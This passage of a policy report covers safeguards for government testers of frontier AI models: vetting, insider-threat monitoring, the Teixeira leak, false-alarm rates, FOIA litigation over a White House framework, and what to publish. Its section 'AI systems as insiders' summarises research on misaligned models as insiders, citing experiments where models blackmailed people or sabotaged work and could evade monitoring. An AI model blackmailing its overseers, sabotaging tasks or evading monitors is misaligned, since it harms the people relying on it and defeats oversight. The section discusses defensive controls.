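- the agency rates every testing post as high risk and finishes the investigation before it opens an account
- continuous vetting covers each tester until her access ends
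- testers report job offers, paid requests and unusual questions about the model
- the agency monitors the laptops used for the test, including the unclassified ones
- one official outside the test team receives concerns and can suspend an account the same day.

The agency should confirm to the developer that each tester meets these conditions, without handing over her file. The developer needs to know that "Tester 14" passed her investigation, but has no good reason to know about her divorce or overdraft.

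### Four people on the same test

Colleagues who read the same score sheet can be subject to very different rules. The table shows the rules that would usually apply to four of them, though individual agencies may be stricter.

| Person | Screening | Duty to report foreign contacts and finances | Insider-threat programme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA analyst | Top-secret clearance | Yes | Yes, with monitoring of classified networks | Work done outside those networks |
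| CAISI scientist without a clearance | Depends on the post's risk rating | Only if the post is sensitive | Possibly none that covers her | Unclassified trade secrets on an ordinary laptop |
| Contractor | Clearance for classified work; otherwise depends on the contract | Yes, if cleared | Employer must have one if it does classified work | Other clients, who may include a rival developer |
| Short-term technology hire | Depends on the post, as for permanent staff | Only if cleared or in a sensitive post | Depends on clearance and agency policy | Little time for managers to get to know him |

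The NSA analyst is the most closely monitored, but she loses part of that protection if she queries a model on the developer's servers from an unclassified laptop. The CAISI scientist would be no better protected in that situation and would be less likely to have had any training on recruitment by spies.

Short-term hires may become more common because the White House order told the Office of Personnel Management to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, which places technologists in agencies for a limited time. These hires may know more about frontier models than anyone else in the office, but a manager who has known them for only six weeks will find it hard to judge whether they are behaving strangely. The agency should give them narrower access at first and ask their previous managers about them.

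### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had passed screening for a top-secret clearance, a check that a CAISI scientist might never face. He had access to a classified intelligence network that he helped maintain. From about February 2022 he posted classified information on the chat platform Discord, first as typed text and later as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty the following year and received 15 years in prison.

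The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that people in his unit had noticed his behaviour four times:

| Date | What colleagues saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence unrelated to his job | Told his supervisor; nobody wrote it down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was copying from intelligence onto a sticky note | Told him to shred it, but didn't check that he had; wrote a memo |
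| 25 October 2022 | He asked detailed questions at a briefing and seemed to know secrets he didn't need | Ordered him to stop his research; wrote a memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a memo; gave security officials a much milder account |

Three people deliberately withheld details they knew they had a duty to report. Some in the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a proper report from any of the three might have shortened the leak by several months. The investigation found no evidence that the leaker's supervisors knew he was publishing anything, so he may have seemed nosy to them rather than dangerous.

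The unit had also made nosiness seem normal by encouraging its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand why their work mattered. Some staff believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on the network. On night shifts, he could be alone for hours with a printer that nobody monitored. Investigators had found some negative information during his background check, but the unit never received it.

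According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*, 15 people faced disciplinary or other administrative action, and the commander of the wing lost his post. These penalties may encourage other supervisors to report, but they could also lead them to write nothing down. A better lesson for model testing is to make the first response to a report mild. If reporting a colleague meant only that an official outside the team paused the colleague's account for a day and asked what she was doing, people would have less reason to keep quiet.

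CAISI could easily repeat the unit's mistake with the briefings. To raise morale, a test leader might invite the whole office to a demonstration of an unreleased model. Nobody would then think it odd if an administrator later asked how the developer had trained the model.

### Other evidence on performance

In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that dozens of employees at the immigration agency USCIS had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). Department officials disputed this, calling it "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. If the inspector general is right, the failure resembles the one in Teixeira's unit, where officials also had a warning and left the person in place.

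In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, also urged the director of national intelligence to act on GAO's priority recommendations. It said these could strengthen oversight of clearances (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

None of these audits measures how many insiders the programmes catch or deter. Failures are much easier to count than successes, because someone deterred from stealing a file by a warning banner never appears in an inspector general's report.

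### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detection system will mostly accuse innocent people, because malicious insiders are rare. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, one of whom is stealing information. Its system has a 90% chance of flagging the thief and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent employee:

expected true alarms = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

expected false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

That is about 111 false alarms for each expected true one. An employee the system flags therefore has a less than 1% chance of being the thief, although the system sounds 90% or even 99% accurate.

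Real systems may do worse, because they check people repeatedly. If the 1% applied to each working day, the agency would get about 100 false alarms a day, or 25,000 a year. At an hour each, reviewing them would take about 13 full-time staff. NASA's three programme staff could not have reviewed them all, and would probably have started closing alerts unread.

Making the system less sensitive reduces false alarms but misses more thieves. The US National Research Council's 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* calculated this trade-off for a group of 10,000 people that included 10 spies. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the test were set to fail only about 40 innocent people, it would catch just two spies.

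A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. In the first example, suppose staff also compare each alert with personnel and travel records, and this check is as accurate as the first and independent of it. On average, about one false alarm and 0.81 true alarms would remain, so a person flagged twice would have roughly a 45% chance of being the thief. That is enough to justify an inquiry, but not a punishment. In practice the two checks may not be independent, because a divorce, for example, could lead an employee both to work odd hours and to run up debts.

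A short access list keeps the number of alerts manageable, though it doesn't make each alert more reliable. With 40 testers and a false-alarm rate of 1% per person per year, an agency would expect one false alarm every two and a half years. It could investigate each alert carefully and apologise when it was wrong. Staff could also set triggers that suit the test, such as a login after the test has ended, instead of ones that must work for a whole department.

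### Privacy, whistleblowing and recruitment

Monitoring reveals many things unrelated to leaks. Software that records keystrokes on a work laptop would capture a message to a doctor. The task force's guide lists mental health records, complaints about lateness and equal opportunity complaints among the personnel records that can be useful. It also warns that the information insider-risk programmes handle can be highly embarrassing or damage careers. The Minimum Standards restrict these records to programme staff who need them.

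An agency testing a model should use much less information about its staff. If testers work on separate laptops, the agency can monitor those closely without monitoring their ordinary computers. It should also ignore equal opportunity complaints, since reporting discrimination is a legal right and not a sign of disloyalty.

Whistleblowers are harder to protect because monitoring software can't distinguish a tester who copies a suppressed finding for an inspector general from one who copies it for a rival. Executive Order 13587 bars the bodies and activities it created from seeking to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. But by the time a person has read enough to tell the two cases apart, the agency knows who complained. Testers should therefore have a way to reach the inspector general that the programme doesn't monitor. If an alert turns out to involve such a report,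 the inspector general's office should take over the case before the tester's managers hear about it.

Strict vetting may also drive away the people CAISI most needs. A skilled tester can probably find a better-paid job with a company that won't ask about her foreign friends or past drug use, and she may not wait months for an answer. Kyzer, who takes the threat from foreign recruiters seriously, still argues that agencies shouldn't make it harder to hire the talent they need.

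Faster vetting would help, and a DCSA official says advanced AI can cut parts of the process from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Interviews and difficult judgements will presumably still take time. An agency can avoid much of the delay by vetting a group of testers before any developer submits a model, and by requiring a full clearance only when the test is classified.

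### AI systems as insiders

Some insiders at an agency may soon be AI systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, note that models already work on classified US military networks, while most insider-risk rules define an insider as a person. They propose that agencies test each model in conditions like those of its intended job, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would prevent harm even if it evaded both. Their evidence of models blackmailing people or sabotaging work comes mainly from experiments, and they concede that it doesn't show deployed models will behave this way. They go too far in calling human and AI insider risk "functionally indistinguishable". A model has no career to lose and can run as thousands of copies, but an agency can also record everything it reads and shut it off at once. Their proposal is still good for model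 testing, because even a well-behaved office assistant with broad access can show officials things they aren't authorised to see. An assistant should therefore have its own entry on the access list, with a named official responsible for it, and should be able to open only the files its task requires.

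## Requests from outside the access list

Journalists, senators, auditors, judges and foreign governments outside the access list will ask for model information, and some have a legal right to part of it. An agency should send all these requests to the official who keeps the list. Often the person asking needs only a score or a copy of the rules, which the official can supply without disclosing the rest.

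### Four exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone, including a rival developer, can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), a letter from the nonprofit Protect Democracy to the Commerce Department and other agencies, cites two limits on withholding. An agency may withhold information only if releasing it would harm an interest that an exemption protects or break another law, and it must still release any part of a record it can reasonably separate. If the requester sues, the agency has to justify what it withheld, and the judge may read the records in private.

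Four exemptions matter most for model information:

| Exemption | What it protects | What the agency must show | Model information it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified information | An authorised official classified it properly, and release could reasonably be expected to damage national security | Scores from the classified benchmark |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | The statute requires withholding or sets particular criteria for it, and the record falls within the statute | Some results of joint research with a company |
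| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | It came from outside the government, and its owner keeps it private | Training methods, customer lists, release dates |
| 5 | Internal deliberation, legal advice and presidential communications | The record is internal to the government and a legal privilege covers it; for deliberation, it came before a decision and helped officials reach it | Draft assessments |

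Exemption 4 became much easier to use in 2019, when the Supreme Court decided *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The Court rejected a test, used by many courts since the 1970s, that usually required the government to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. Commercial information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

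The Court left open whether a government promise of confidentiality is necessary, so a developer should get one in writing. If the developer tells CAISI a launch date under such a promise and tells nobody else, Exemption 4 should cover the date. The Trade Secrets Act would then generally prevent CAISI from choosing to release it.

Unclassified test scores are harder to protect. CAISI produces the scores itself, so it may struggle to argue that it obtained them from the developer. Exemption 5 could cover a draft report but probably not the final one. The law on cooperative research agreements may help, because its five-year protection for some joint results also applies to FOIA requests. A developer that wants this protection should have that law named in the agreement.

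### Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director

Protect Democracy sent its letter on 7 August 2026, four days after the White House announced it had finished the framework. The letter went to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which led work on the framework, and to the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Protect Democracy asked each for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. It also asked for the terms, legal basis and participants of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had launched in July.

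Protect Democracy asked the four agencies to process its request quickly. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The science office asked the group to submit the request by a different route, and the other two agencies did not answer the request for faster processing. On 1 September the group sued all four in federal court in Washington and asked for an injunction to make them respond quickly.

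Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the information would be out of date within weeks, since each new model passed through a review that outsiders couldn't examine. The group said it did not want the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Its concern about delay was reasonable. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, the government's backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one. That is long enough for five consecutive 30-day model reviews.

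On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the later refusal came despite an agreement that month. Such agreements usually set a timetable and leave the agency free to claim exemptions, so the government may not have broken this one.

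ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page, Bot Mutiny reports, on the ground that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. With the letter came a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, in which an agency describes each withheld record and gives its legal reason:

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
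|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 in total | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government's case is strongest on the draft order. The draft dates from nine days before the president signed the final version, and the index describes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. But the government also named this draft as the record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. FOIA doesn't require an agency to write a new explanation, so Protect Democracy could win the case and still not learn which law authorises the programmes. The index also lists no GOLD EAGLE terms.

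The government also has a fair argument about the names in the emails. It says they come from confidential customer lists that companies gave ONCD, and such lists would help a thief choose a target. A judge may still ask why ONCD couldn't black out the names and release any conditions of access in the emails.

The framework itself is the most doubtful case. On 3 August a White House official implied that it was unclassified, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) adds that the June order calls for classified benchmarking but not for a classified framework. Yet the October letter claims Exemption 1, which covers only classified information, and warns of "grave damage to national security".

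Both statements could be true. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, officials should have shown it only to company staff with clearances.

The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law protects technical details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, and a procedure for reviewing models doesn't fit that description well.

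Exemption 5 is also hard to apply here. Courts generally don't let an agency withhold a policy as deliberative once the agency has adopted it, and officials have shown this policy to companies with their own interests in it. The White House could reply that the document is still changing, or that it is covered by the presidential communications privilege, which can protect final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely within the government.

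Judges defer heavily to the executive branch on national security, so Exemption 1 could decide the case even if the other grounds fail. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, may also test the government's claims. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports that he filed his own request and argued that ONCD has no executive privilege.

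### Congress

FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, but it also doesn't let an individual senator demand a score sheet. Committees can subpoena information, while members acting alone mostly have to request it.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 3 August 2026), five Democratic senators asked six senior officials how the administration decides who may use frontier models. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would suit handling rules, because officials could publish most of them and put anything dangerous to disclose in the annex.

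The senators asked which officials assess models, how companies can contest a decision while protecting confidential business information, and how agencies record the changes they ask developers to make. They did not ask how many people can see a developer's information or what happens to it after a test, so they would learn little about the safeguards even from a full answer.

Congress can also go directly to developers. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a House committee's staff a classified briefing that covered their recent models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A developer can choose what to reveal at such a meeting, which protects its secrets. But it usually doesn't know whether the NSA deletes its files on time, so it can't tell the committee.

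Sharing secrets with Congress carries a risk that no agreement can remove. Members can see classified information without a clearance, though their staff need one, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. If a senator described a training method at a hearing, the method's owner could not successfully sue her.

Agencies should share only the material an inquiry requires. A committee investigating whether officials misused a test model needs the test plan and the logs, which its staff could read in a secure room. It rarely needs the training method and almost never needs the weights. When a committee makes a formal request, the agency can tell the developer what it plans to hand over, but it should not alert the developer when an employee approaches Congress as a whistleblower.

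### CAISI's halted reports

CAISI's published reports gave Congress and the public some view of its work. On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre as national security concerns grew. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supported the NSA's work on the subject but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

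A complete halt would be hard to justify as protection for developers. Some of CAISI's best-known reports concern DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. CAISI had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as 1 May, and it could test that model without receiving anything in confidence. Budd argued that such findings help businesses avoid unsafe products. The government might still want to hide its test methods, or how much it knows about Chinese models, but it could cut those details from a report.

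The case for secrecy is stronger when an American model has not been released. A report describing an unfixed weakness could help attackers, and even disclosing that a test took place could reveal an upcoming launch. CAISI could hold such a report until the model is public and the developer has had time, perhaps 60 days, to fix what the testers found.

### Auditors and courts

Auditors can check safeguards without making secrets public. The GAO has a legal right to most agency records and must keep them as confidential as the agency does. It can sue an agency that withholds records, unless they relate to activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence, which may include some of the NSA's work.

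Inspectors general have broad access inside their own departments, so the Commerce Department's inspector general can examine CAISI. The NSA also has one, although the Secretary of War can stop some Defense Department audits on national security grounds. ONCD, which led work on the framework, is one of the hardest offices to audit because the White House has no inspector general.

An auditor checking compliance with the handling rules needs the access list, the login records and the destruction certificates, plus a sample of session contents if she suspects misuse. She doesn't need to use the model, so the agency should add her to the list for those items only, with an end date.

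Courts can demand more, but they can also limit who else sees it. Suppose a hospital sues a developer after an attack and subpoenas CAISI's test results. CAISI's testers would normally need their department's permission before testifying or handing over documents. If the judge wanted the results, she could seal them and let only outside lawyers and experts see them. An agreement should require CAISI to tell the developer about a subpoena in time for the developer to request these limits. If the case is between two AI companies, the developer should also ask the judge to exclude the rival's in-house lawyers, who may advise on the rival's products.

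### Another agency

When another agency asks for test results, the agency that holds them should make the same need-to-know decision it makes for its own staff. It should also consider who will answer FOIA requests afterwards. If CAISI sends a report to the Treasury, a journalist can request it from either one, and a Treasury records officer may not recognise a training method described in it.

Protect Democracy asked each agency to refer any document that came from another office back to that office. An agreement could require the same for model information, so that CAISI reviews every request for its reports, including copies held elsewhere.

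### The British testers

Allies can get model information either from a developer, which can give their testers access to the model, or from the US government, which can pass on its own test results. Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported on 24 September that the White House's ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute.

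A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That aim can justify a short delay, since a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them. But British banks and hospitals use much of the same software, and the delay gives their defenders less time to repair it. British testers may also find a danger that the Americans missed, which the developer would want to know about before launch.

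On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the policy and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. Butcher (2026) says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, so the evidence for the reversal is mainly The Telegraph's report.

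Butcher calls the September request an order, while Politico and Reuters call it a request. A developer can legally refuse a request, but after the June export controls few would want to. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written before this dispute, warned that decisions about model access were quietly moving out of open politics. The British case fits that description, since the public learned of both the request and its reversal from newspapers. A published rule, such as a ten-day American head start, would let the institute plan its tests.

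If the US government passes on its own results instead, it can mark them for release to Britain alone. The developer's agreement should require the developer's consent for anything that contains its secrets. Britain's freedom of information law applies to the institute because it is part of a government department. That law has exemptions for information given in confidence, commercial interests and material from other states. The developer should ask the institute to consult it before answering a freedom of information request.

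### How much to publish

Officials have three good reasons for secrecy. They write more candidly about a model's dangers if they expect their notes to stay private. Spies and thieves could use test results or customer lists. And developers can leave a voluntary scheme, so they will share less if they expect the information to reach the press.

These reasons apply mainly to model information. A developer owns its training methods and loses money if they leak. But a rule that testers must use managed laptops belongs to the government, and the developer usually benefits when outsiders can check whether testers follow it. The government already publishes its rules for classified information, its minimum standards for insider-threat programmes and NIST's catalogue of security controls, while keeping the information they protect secret.

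A few details, such as alert triggers and the location of a test facility, should remain secret too. But hiding the rest of the rules prevents outsiders from telling whether the safeguards exist and gives companies inside the process an advantage. A developer that has seen the framework can prepare a secure test room months before its next model is ready, while a newcomer may first hear of the requirement when its review begins. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition. Nobody has shown that they did so here, but secrecy could still restrain competition.

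In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs full access to the framework while writing its own rules for frontier AI. The coalition also has a good case for publication, because smaller developers and the public, unlike Congress, could not get that access in private.

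The best course is to publish the handling rules and some evidence that officials follow them, and keep the model information secret:

| Publish | Keep secret | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on accounts, logs, sharing and destruction | Alert triggers, locations and system settings | Have someone outside the test team review what stays secret |
| Number of people on access lists, by agency | Their names and the models they test | Give totals twice a year, so that a sudden rise doesn't reveal a particular test |
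| Audit findings | Weaknesses that the agency hasn't fixed | Publish after the repair, or a summary within a year |
| Number and causes of breaches | The leaked information, and the developer's name if naming it would add to the harm | Tell the developer at once and the public later |

Governments already publish figures like these. The EPA disclosed the number of contractor employees who could see confidential chemical data, but not their names. US intelligence agencies release a yearly estimate of how many foreigners they target under one surveillance law. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries of AI safety incidents.

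Even a simple count of the people with access could be useful. If it rose from 40 people at CAISI in January to 900 people across 11 agencies by July, a senator or a developer would know to ask why. The figures would reveal nothing about how any model works.

Published rules can mislead if nobody checks compliance. The EPA had rules for its health database, but most general users of one application still had access they didn't need. Audit findings are therefore more valuable than the rules. An agency that reports no breaches may have excellent security, or it may have missed a theft, as the CIA did for about a year. Agencies should also publish how often they stage test thefts and how often their staff catch them.

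Some developers will object that news of a breach could hurt their share price even if the report doesn't name them. Delaying the report would reduce this risk, though journalists may still work out which company was involved. The remaining risk seems worth accepting because the report would show every other developer whether an agency can keep a secret.

ONCD could begin by releasing the seven-page framework with any classified thresholds blacked out. Without waiting for that, a developer with a CAISI agreement could ask for permission to publish the handling clauses, and smaller companies could then ask CAISI for the same terms.
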